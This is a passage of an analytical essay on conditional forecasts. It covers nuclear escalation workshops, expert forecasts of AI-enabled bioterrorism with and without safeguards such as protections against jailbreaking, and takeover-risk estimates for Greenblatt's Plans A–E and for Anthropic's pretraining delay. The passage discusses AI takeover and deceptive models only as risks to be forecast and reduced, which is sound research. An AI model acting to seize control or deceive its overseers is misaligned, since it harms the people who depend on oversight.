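A smaller study raises doubts about whether experts can estimate nuclear risks at all. For *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, held three one-day workshops with a total of 36 nuclear specialists, skilled forecasters and other experts. One workshop dealt with crises between the United States and North Korea, one with Russia and one with China. Each group considered four invented crises, set in 2029, in which 25 people had already died. The participants estimated how likely each crisis was to climb from one step to the next:

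- **Step 0:** the initial crisis
- **Step 1:** another 100 deaths
- **Step 2:** the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
- **Step 3:** the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
- **Step 4:** the United States uses a nuclear weapon
- **Step 5:** the adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state

They could also give probabilities for skipping steps.

Participants' estimates of the chance that one of the China crises would reach step 5 differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one participant's answers imply an all-out nuclear war after about eleven seconds, while another's imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

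The Carnegie researchers argue that the disagreement reflects how poorly anyone understands escalation, not the method. But the method must account for some of it, because multiplying probabilities magnifies differences. Giving each of the five steps a 10% chance yields one in 100,000, while giving each step 1% yields one in 10 billion. Some participants also struggled with conditional probability. The experts in the FRI study, who answered a single direct question about the years to 2045, gave much closer estimates, although that doesn't mean they were right.

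The Carnegie researchers then calculated how much a 1% reduction in the chance of each step would reduce the chance of all-out war. The three workshops gave broadly similar rankings, with the steps from 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5 ranked highest. This agreement is partly due to arithmetic, because if a crisis can only climb one step at a time, a 1% reduction at any step lowers the final probability by 1%, whether that probability is one in 100,000 or one in 10 billion. But some participants thought a crisis might jump straight to the top, so the workshops could have produced quite different rankings.

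The rankings are of limited use unless someone knows how to make the top steps less likely. When the researchers told participants which step mattered most by their own estimates, many struggled to name a practical measure that would help. The researchers see more promise in preventing early nuclear alerts. Participants estimated that if an adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert, there is a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people will have died by then. Countries have alerted their nuclear forces several times, so analysts have cases to study.

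Hotlines were a prominent suggestion at all three workshops. This gives some support to the FRI study's most popular policy, though the two studies drew on some of the same people. Participants warned that an adversary might not answer or might not believe what it heard, but they generally thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

For every crisis, the participants disagreed about the most likely route to all-out war, naming at least five between them. A hotline could stop a war that starts with a misread radar signal, but it may do little about a leader who is losing a conventional war and decides to use a nuclear weapon. Two experts who both say that a hotline network would cut the risk by 25% may therefore have different wars in mind, and a government would learn more by asking each of them which wars the network would prevent. The Carnegie researchers similarly advise leaders in a crisis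 to ask their advisers individually which route they consider most likely.

The researchers conclude that forecasting "will not yield reliable estimates" of how different courses of action would change the likelihood of escalation. If that is right, it undermines the FRI study, which asked for similar estimates. But the workshops didn't test this directly, because they asked how likely each step was, not how much a particular policy would change that likelihood. People may be able to judge that a hotline would prevent a quarter of wars without knowing how common wars would be. In the FRI study, two groups with very different headline forecasts gave similar answers to such a question, though both could be wrong.

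### Officials and nuclear forecasts

Open Nuclear Network planned to present the FRI study at an event alongside a meeting of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to its press release *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). In July 2025 it held a webinar with FRI and two other forecasting groups, which its *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025) describes as working with it to apply forecasting to nuclear risk. These events may have brought the estimates to diplomats' attention, but they are not evidence that a government or funder acted on them.

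There is better evidence that forecasts from intelligence agencies have influenced nuclear decisions. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* cites the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that in autumn 2022 US intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. After being briefed on this conditional forecast, President Biden reportedly spoke of "Armageddon", and the fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow about the consequences of using nuclear weapons.

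In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, acknowledged that the United States had been reluctant to supply Ukraine with long-range weapons partly because of concerns about nuclear use. He said that even an increase in the risk from 5% to 15% would be extremely serious. This caution left Ukraine without weapons it wanted. Blinken's reasoning resembles a policy-relative forecast, because he was concerned with how much supplying the weapons might raise the risk. But he gave the two percentages as an illustration, and nobody knows whether withholding the weapons made nuclear use any less likely.

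## Forecasts with and without safeguards: AI and human-caused epidemics

A forecast of an AI safeguard's effect has to specify how capable AI has become, because AI may become much more dangerous while governments are still debating the safeguard. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have existed for eighty years, so a forecaster can estimate what a hotline would achieve without first guessing how destructive the weapons will be.

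Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts of human-caused epidemics with and without safeguards in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. FRI recruited some of the experts through AI and biosecurity workshops and think tanks in the field, so they may worry more about this risk than biologists in general. But the superforecasters, whom FRI chose for their record on geopolitical questions, gave similar answers.

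### Capabilities first, then safeguards

The participants gave a new probability of an epidemic in 2028 for each of 13 scenarios in which large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had reached a given level of ability by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments.

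For the questions about safeguards, participants assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, then estimated the risk with and without two kinds of safeguard. Under the first, the most advanced AI models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections, and AI companies would have to guard against *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Under the second, major economies would require companies that make custom DNA to check who their customers are and screen orders for dangerous sequences.

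| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the headline probability) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

The safeguards cut the risk by about two-thirds, from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes nearly all of the increase due to AI. TIME's July 2025 coverage of the study combined figures from two different scenarios when it described the risk rising to 1.5% and said that safeguards could bring it back down to 0.4%.

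*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a separate model to estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make viruses capable of causing one and helped them plan attacks. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. By coincidence, the increase of 0.85 percentage points equals the reduction that FRI's experts expect from safeguards. If the epidemics those experts forecast were as deadly, the safeguards would prevent about 12,000 expected deaths a year. At the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic, they would prevent 850 a year.

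The forecasts with and without safeguards assume equally helpful AI, so they largely avoid the problem of common causes that affects decision markets. However, participants may still have credited the screening laws with benefits that would come from the international cooperation needed to pass them in every major economy.

In the forecast for the virology test, part of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect faster AI progress in general, and not the help that a model with this score would give an attacker. Anyone who learned in early 2026 that AI had matched the virologists would also have learned that AI was progressing faster than expected and would probably be even more capable by 2028.

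### The condition was already true

In April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, researchers at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, announced that AI had passed the virology test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top virologists. Most participants hadn't expected this until after 2030. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the FRI study, had been testing AI systems for this ability without the participants' knowledge. AI had probably also met a second of FRI's conditions, which was to do well on long-form questions about biological threats.

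The headline forecast was therefore out of date before FRI published it. To be consistent, a forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test must give AI at most a 20% chance of passing (0.3 / 1.5). The conditional forecast was still usable, because a reader who trusted it could replace 0.3% with 1.5% as soon as SecureBio announced its result.

TIME did much the same in its headline, "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". But the experts had only predicted what they would think if AI passed the test, and nobody had asked them again. An expert who assumed that AI was years from passing might have pictured a much more capable system than o3, one that could guide an amateur through a whole project. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a more recent AI model, cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not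 the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. It also reports that specialists scored only 21.1% on the questions that don't require images, so an AI system can beat them and still get many answers wrong.

TIME reported that FRI planned to survey the same experts again. In the meantime, another FRI survey provides an indirect check. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters for a project that began in August 2025, months after AI had passed the test. The forecasters' median for 2028 was still 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

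The second panel was far less worried than the first panel's 1.5% suggested informed people would be. The most likely explanation is that passing the test turned out to be less alarming than it had sounded in advance. The two panels may also have had different views, and some members of the second may have taken new safeguards into account.

### A trial of AI help, and what it did to the forecasts

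The second survey concerned a more direct measure of danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models. They spent eight weeks on tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

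With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have helped a little or not at all, but a fivefold effect looks unlikely for models from that time.

The forecasters had expected more. Before they saw the results, the median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

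| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, the virologists did worst despite their knowledge of laboratory work, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts fell in between. Parry and colleagues treat this ranking with caution because the groups were small and the differences weren't statistically significant. The ranking also depends on what is being predicted. The virologists greatly overestimated how often beginners would succeed, but their medians imply a smaller benefit from AI than the superforecasters' do, and one closer to the pooled estimate, a ratio of 1.4. That ratio matters at least as much as the success rate for judging the danger from AI.

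Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Those 15 had started out a little less worried than the others, but opinion varied so much that the difference is only weak evidence of who is right. In the first survey, a quarter of all the forecasters had put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more.

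Forecasters also imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of people with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it (a fivefold uplift), and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI.

A fivefold uplift therefore only about doubles the risk. These answers fit a model in which 0.2 percentage points of the risk don't depend on beginners and another 0.1 points grow in proportion to beginners' success. That gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7% for a fivefold uplift and 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2% for a tenfold one, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. The fixed part makes sense because the definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and because trained scientists already know the basics that a chatbot could teach.

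The 1.3% is also very close to the 1.25% that the first panel's experts gave if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The two conditions are similar, since most of the second panel thought that success in the trial would go along with that ability. Forecasts tied to what people can do with AI's help were more stable than the forecast tied to a test score. Both panels could be wrong, but a government choosing a condition to watch would do better to use a trial of this kind than a test score.

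The forecasters didn't expect the alarming results soon. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts could prove too low, as those for the virology test did. The trial also used models that are now well over a year old.

### What companies and governments did

AI companies had begun to act on the same reasoning before FRI published its study. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded from the available evidence that getting information from current LLMs did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with getting it from the internet. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI had decided by April 2025 that its models were approaching the point where they could make bioterrorism substantially more likely. In May, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model had improved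 people's performance on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons by a factor of 2.53. The company also switched on stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3.

Anthropic's decision has the same structure as the FRI study, since a measured capability led to a safeguard. But Anthropic made it two months before the study appeared, in response to a trial in its own tests rather than a forecast of the number of epidemics. By July, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) was describing several layers of defence as developers' general practice. The forum is an industry body, so this is the companies' own account of what they do.

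Screening of DNA orders has an even longer history. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that an industry group promoted it for years, but it remained largely voluntary for decades. In April 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and the White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers to these researchers must check their customers and run orders through screening software that a government agency has verified. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

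This precaution has a real cost for laboratories and closely resembles one of the measures in the FRI study. But Hopkins attributes its political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and past biosecurity incidents. In a June 2026 open letter, reproduced in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of major AI companies and many scientists asked Congress to make screening compulsory. The letter mentions that AI now outperforms virologists on questions about laboratory procedures but cites no forecast of epidemics. It calls the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and argues that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

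No public evidence shows that the forecasts caused any of these decisions, though they may have reinforced a case people were already making. People who disagreed about the size of the risk could all support a cheap measure with a long history, much as the two groups in the nuclear study ranked the policies in the same order.

### Reassurance before the safeguards exist

A critic could object that publishing the 0.4% forecast is dangerous. An official who hears that safeguards bring the risk nearly back to normal may conclude that somebody has dealt with the problem, and an AI company may cite the figure when it releases a more capable model. If the safeguards then arrive late or work badly, the forecast will have encouraged people to take more risk.

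The coverage so far offers little support for this. TIME put the fivefold increase in its headline and left the safeguards for the end. It quoted Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, as saying that there are "good policy responses", but he was calling for those responses, not reporting that governments had adopted them. One article isn't enough to show how officials react, though, and the figure does make it easy to mistake proposed safeguards for existing ones.

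FRI's defenders can reply that a government can learn what it has to do from the 0.4% forecast and its conditions, but not from a bare 1.25%. This holds only if people repeat all the conditions. FRI itself leaves one out of its key findings, where it attributes the 0.4% to compulsory screening and protections against jailbreaking. It mentions the requirement that advanced models be proprietary only later in the summary. That may be the hardest condition to meet, since developers still publish models that anyone can download and modify, and a ban in one country wouldn't bind developers in another.

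The other conditions are only partly in place. Companies have protections against jailbreaking, but Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards aren't enough. The American screening policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and it won't be fully in force until October 2027. Bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a 2030 target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, but even if the industry meets it, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen both.

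Better coverage wouldn't guarantee the full benefit either. In Wang Fang's Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that screening addresses only one route to a dangerous pathogen, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* calls screening essential but insufficient, partly because AI may help people design sequences that current methods don't recognise. When the FRI participants forecast the effect of a requirement, some may have assumed it would work better than it will.

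Suppose an official thinks AI will be able to help half of non-experts by 2028 and gives the full set of safeguards a 50% chance of being in place by then. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 1.25%, or about 0.8%, twice the 0.4% risk with the full safeguards in place. With the partial measures that governments have adopted, such as screening for federally funded buyers alone, the risk is probably between 0.4% and 1.25%.

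The trial could also reassure people prematurely, since opponents of regulation can cite it as proof that AI doesn't help amateurs. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defence before the danger becomes undeniable. The dates support her argument. The American policy will have taken 29 months to go from presidential order to full force, even though it revised an existing framework. AI, meanwhile, passed the virology test at least five years earlier than most of FRI's participants expected. A government that began writing rules only after a trial found a fivefold uplift could be exposed to the higher risk for more than two years.

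## Takeover risk under different plans, and the effect of delaying a training run

Officials can write DNA order screening into a rule, but there is no equally settled measure against an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people and keep it. Forecasting the risk of takeover with and without an action therefore requires choosing the action first. Of three attempts since 2023, one used a list of American policies, another used a scale of political will, and the third used the start date of one training run.

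### The AI Pathways workshop

In the spring of 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways for about 20 people. Some were Metaculus Pro Forecasters and the rest were experts on AI or AI policy. Will Aldred, who later questioned the lockout forecasts in the conditional trees study, wrote the report for Metaculus.

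The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI had advanced, whether one actor or many had the best systems, and whether companies and countries were cooperating or competing. The experts named developments that would make each scenario more likely and ranked them. For the top twenty or so, the organisers and experts looked for US government policies, or agreements between the leading companies, that might affect them. Small teams then made the forecasts.

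In one comparison, the median forecast gave a 51% chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 with certain policies on AI hardware, and 68% without them. An actor was at the forefront if it had carried out a training run within a factor of ten of the one that produced transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

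That is a policy-relative forecast of the number of actors, not of takeover. To estimate the policies' effect on takeover risk, a government would also need to know how much having more actors adds to that risk. If takeover had a 30% chance with more than ten actors and a 20% chance with fewer, the hardware policies would lower the risk by 0.17 × 10, or 1.7 percentage points. Someone who thinks the number of actors makes no difference would calculate no reduction from the same forecast. Metaculus acknowledged that hardware policies would have other important effects.

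Only five or six people forecast each question on average, and Metaculus described the results as having "low to moderate resilience", so a little new information might have changed the forecasts a lot. Metaculus planned to hold more workshops, starting that June, and to make them more directly useful for policy.

One group also wrote a story about how a lasting pause in AI development might come about. In it, OpenAI releases GPT-5 in mid-2025. The next year, terrorists use a similarly capable model to blackmail politicians in several countries, some of whom resign or kill themselves. The outcry leads to a treaty against the largest training runs. The story was an illustration, not a prediction, but its date for GPT-5 was almost exactly right (OpenAI released it in August 2025). It was much less accurate in putting China at least five years behind. In November 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that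 American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

The pause in this story follows a disaster, so a forecast conditional on the pause would have the same common-cause problem as prices in decision markets.

### Takeover risk by political will

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, forecast the risk of AI takeover. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he sorted possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. More political will allows more time for safety work, and a different plan makes sense at each level. A fifth level, E, covers futures with almost no political will.

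| Plan | Will and time available | Chance of this situation | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement slows AI for perhaps ten years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government makes extra lead time a top priority, which buys one to three years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company will spend much of its lead, a matter of months, on safety | 25% | 20% |
| D | The leading company won't, but 10 to 30 of its staff work seriously on the problem | 45% | 45% |
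| E | Hardly anyone at the leading company takes the problem seriously | 15% | 75% |

These estimates are one person's judgments and are not based on a data set or formal model. Weighting each risk by how likely its situation is gives an overall takeover probability of about 38%.

The risk ranges from 7% to 75% depending on the plan, which the single figure of 38% doesn't show. Moving from E to D lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, and moving from D to C lowers it by 25. The move from C to B lowers it by only 7 more, and the move from B to A by 6. So on Greenblatt's figures, most of the available reduction comes from changes inside a company, before any government has acted. A chief executive who heard only "38%" could easily think that the company had no control over the risk.

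Persuading that chief executive could change the risk by more or less than the 25 points between D and C, because political will, like a treaty, can have some of the same causes as the risk. To estimate the effect of political will, Greenblatt would have to hold the technical difficulty of the problem and the quality of the people fixed and vary the time.

No one can simply adopt a plan. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* also uses the name Plan C, for a world where a responsible company leads and its leadership would make large sacrifices to prevent takeover, such as slowing down for several months. A company could meet only part of that description, for example by accepting a delay of several weeks and continuing research throughout.

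### From six weeks to two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data, before developers train it for particular kinds of behaviour. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay was mainly meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. No incident had prompted it, and Amodei called it "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

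*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved over 100 technical staff from pretraining and other capabilities work to alignment and related projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The delay was cautious because it meant giving up time in a commercial race.

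A day later the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, published its assessment, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It reports that, in the group's model, the median effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive is only 2 to 3 days.

The model behind this figure predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains. It is built around a loop. AI becomes more capable through more computing power and better methods, researchers find better methods by running experiments, and more capable AI helps them do it faster. Delaying a training run interrupts only part of this loop:

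1. The run starts about 42 days late, but research into better methods continues.
2. In January, the company trains the model with everything its researchers have learned since November. The model arrives later than planned but is better than the one they would have trained in November, which makes up for most of the delay.
3. What the company loses for good is help. For about six weeks, its researchers have to work with an older model when they could have had the new one.
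4. The older model is only somewhat worse, so research is only somewhat slower during those weeks.

A rough calculation shows how small the loss in step 4 must be. A delay of 2.5 days is about 6% of 42 days, so the result is what one would expect if doing without the new model slowed research by 6%. If it slowed research by 25%, the delay would be about ten days. If the company had stopped all its research for six weeks, the delay would be close to the full six weeks. (The actual model tracks many more quantities, and Lifland thinks that it slightly underestimates the effect.)

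The same logic applies to a *waiting period*, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop more capable ones. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days and committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment. Each new model has its own waiting period, so the lost help accumulates.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
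|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland gives these medians and warns that they come from wide distributions. The second row also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. They point out that this is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Their result shows that outsiders can use the model, but because it relies on that same model, it is not evidence that the loop works as the AI Futures Project thinks.

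*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that progress in methods depends on the computing power available for experiments. In its model, halving the growth in computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Using AI to do research doesn't speed up progress in this model, so a rule against it would have almost no effect, while a limit on computing power would slow progress a great deal. The paper acknowledges that its assumption is contestable, and it looks less plausible now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. A government choosing between a waiting period and a limit on computing power would be relying on one of these assumptions, perhaps without realising it.

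### What the estimate leaves out

The two or three days are the delay to a capability, not a change in the probability of takeover. Anthropic's stated reason for waiting was to have better security and alignment when the next model arrived. If the extra work prevents a rival from stealing the weights, or finds a flaw in training that would have made the model deceptive, the benefit could be large even with no delay to dangerous capabilities. To measure that benefit, forecasters would have to estimate the risk of takeover if Anthropic spends the six weeks and the extra staff on safety, and the risk if it starts the run in November. Nobody seems to have published such a pair of forecasts.

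The estimate also captures little of the delay's effect on other companies. Amodei's case for Anthropic depends heavily on the idea that good practices spread. In the same essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If two rivals copied the delay, or if it made a legal waiting period easier to pass, it would have a much greater effect than at one company alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company has to stay near the front to set this kind of example, and so pushes its rivals to race faster. Both effects probably exist, but nobody has measured either.

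In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to steal or learn from. This applies more to a national slowdown than to one company's delay. If another American company reaches the dangerous capabilities first anyway, Anthropic's delay may not change when those capabilities first appear.

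Any such estimate also depends on what would have happened otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them. If the run was never going to start in November, Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying it. Another commenter replies that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public. A third describes the transfer of staff as a separate sacrifice. This transfer seems the best evidence that the company changed its plans, although outsiders can't see how many of those people would have worked on safety anyway.

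Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the AI Futures Project. It could accept the estimate without contradicting Amodei, because he compared the six weeks with the gaps between companies, while the forecasters compared them with the time until dangerous AI arrives. A delay can be expensive for a company and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Before the estimate was published, though, a reader of Amodei's essay could easily have taken a "very substantial" delay to mean that dangerous AI would arrive six weeks later.

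The forecast corrected that impression because it was about a specific action. A single probability of doom could not have done so, because someone who put it at 25% before the announcement could have kept that estimate, or lowered it to 24%, without learning that the delay gained days instead of weeks. The forecast came too late to affect the original decision, but Anthropic can still extend the delay, and Congress has yet to decide on waiting periods.

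The figures may not make anyone more cautious. Lifland uses them to argue for longer waits and, preferably, a pause in AI research while governments negotiate. A company could instead conclude that voluntary delays require a large sacrifice and achieve little, and stop offering them. Critics have also judged the measures inadequate without using a model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

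### Three kinds of forecast

| | AI Pathways (2023) | Greenblatt (2025) | AI Futures Project (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who forecast | Five or six experts and skilled forecasters per question | One researcher | A small group, using its own model |
| Condition | Possible US policies and company agreements | Levels of political will | Pretraining in January instead of November |
| Outcome | Intermediate results, such as the number of leading actors | AI takeover | Date of dangerous capabilities |
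| Timing | Before any decision | Before any decision | A day after the announcement |

The forecast about delaying a training run specifies the most precise action and would be the easiest for a decision-maker to check for mistakes, because anyone can ask what happens to research between November and January. But it doesn't estimate the risk of takeover. Greenblatt's figures do, but their condition is too broad for anyone to put into effect. Combining the two would require estimating how much a month of extra time reduces the risk, and people who work on the problem disagree about that. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, since he doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence. Greenblatt estimates that one to three years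 would still leave a 13% chance of takeover.

### Rating one's own plan

The AI Futures Project makes recommendations as well as forecasts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, and in *AI 2040* the group calls its Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". In that scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively.

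The forecasting group has also proposed an alternative to Amodei's waiting period. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year if it started in January 2027. By comparison, Amodei's waiting period would gain a few months, and Anthropic's delay gains two or three days.

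Part of the gap comes from how strict each measure is. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to develop more capable AI, so a 15% limit would cut that by more than three-quarters. The wait only keeps researchers from using the newest model for 60 days. A fair comparison would be between a strict limit and a strict wait, perhaps of a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), from two members of the group, finds limits on computing power about as good as waits or slightly better. It suggests combining them, and pushing for the more feasible one if they differ greatly in feasibility.

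There are also signs of restraint. Lifland says that the group's model makes Anthropic's delay look a little less useful than it is, which a biased critic would be unlikely to volunteer. He calls even the 14-day wait "non-negligible". Larsen and Dean say that their year would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover. The model is also open to inspection, which allowed Gould and Bostock to run it. The group's general views may still have shaped the model. Its predicted date for the full automation of coding moved by three to five years between versions, so its dates are not precise. The difference between the dates from two runs of the same model is usually more stable than either date, because many of the errors affect both runs equally. But an error in the estimate of how much AI speeds up research would affect the difference directly.

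Companies have at least as strong a motive to judge their own plans kindly. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% when a competitor does, stopping makes a good outcome less likely. That conclusion follows from the two policy-relative forecasts, but a competitor who reversed the numbers could use the same argument. If both companies reason this way, both will race, and at least one of them will be wrong about which is safer. In this case the conditional forecasts favor racing, while a single 20% chance of things going wrong might have encouraged more caution.

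Advocates can also judge a plan too generously without any commercial interest in it. In *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, a speaker who had presented a plan for AI safety admits he had lost sight of how terrible a 10% to 20% chance of takeover is. He had once thought the risk much higher, so the range felt comfortable, and spending much of his time arguing with more pessimistic people had led him to defend the plan's chances. Conversations with Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, who develops safety standards for AI companies, made him notice this.

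Greenblatt could be suspected of a similar bias, because Redwood Research studies ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and a company with little political will could adopt many of them. Someone who had spent years on such methods might well underestimate the risk under Plans C and D. One of the organisers of AI Pathways was a campaign group whose open letter had just called for a six-month pause, although each team included independent forecasters.

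A funder or government can reduce this bias by asking for forecasts of a plan's effects from people who favor a different plan. Anthropic's staff could estimate what a 15% limit on computing power would do, and the AI Futures Project could estimate the benefit of six weeks of alignment work. Both could state their assumptions before seeing the other's answer. If Anthropic's researchers thought the limit would gain a year, that would be much stronger evidence than the same estimate from the people who proposed the limit.

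## Epidemic projections that governments acted on: Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

Epidemics offer a better test of conditional forecasts than AI takeover does, because forecasts of AI takeover are hard to check and few officials have had to act on one. In September 2014 and again in March 2020, while governments were still deciding what to do, they received projections of how many people would fall ill or die under different policies. The projections gave numbers of cases and deaths instead of probabilities, but officials could use them to compare policies just as they could use probabilities. Epidemiologists also had more evidence than AI forecasters, since they could measure how fast cases were growing.

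### Ebola: 1.4 million cases, or an epidemic nearly over

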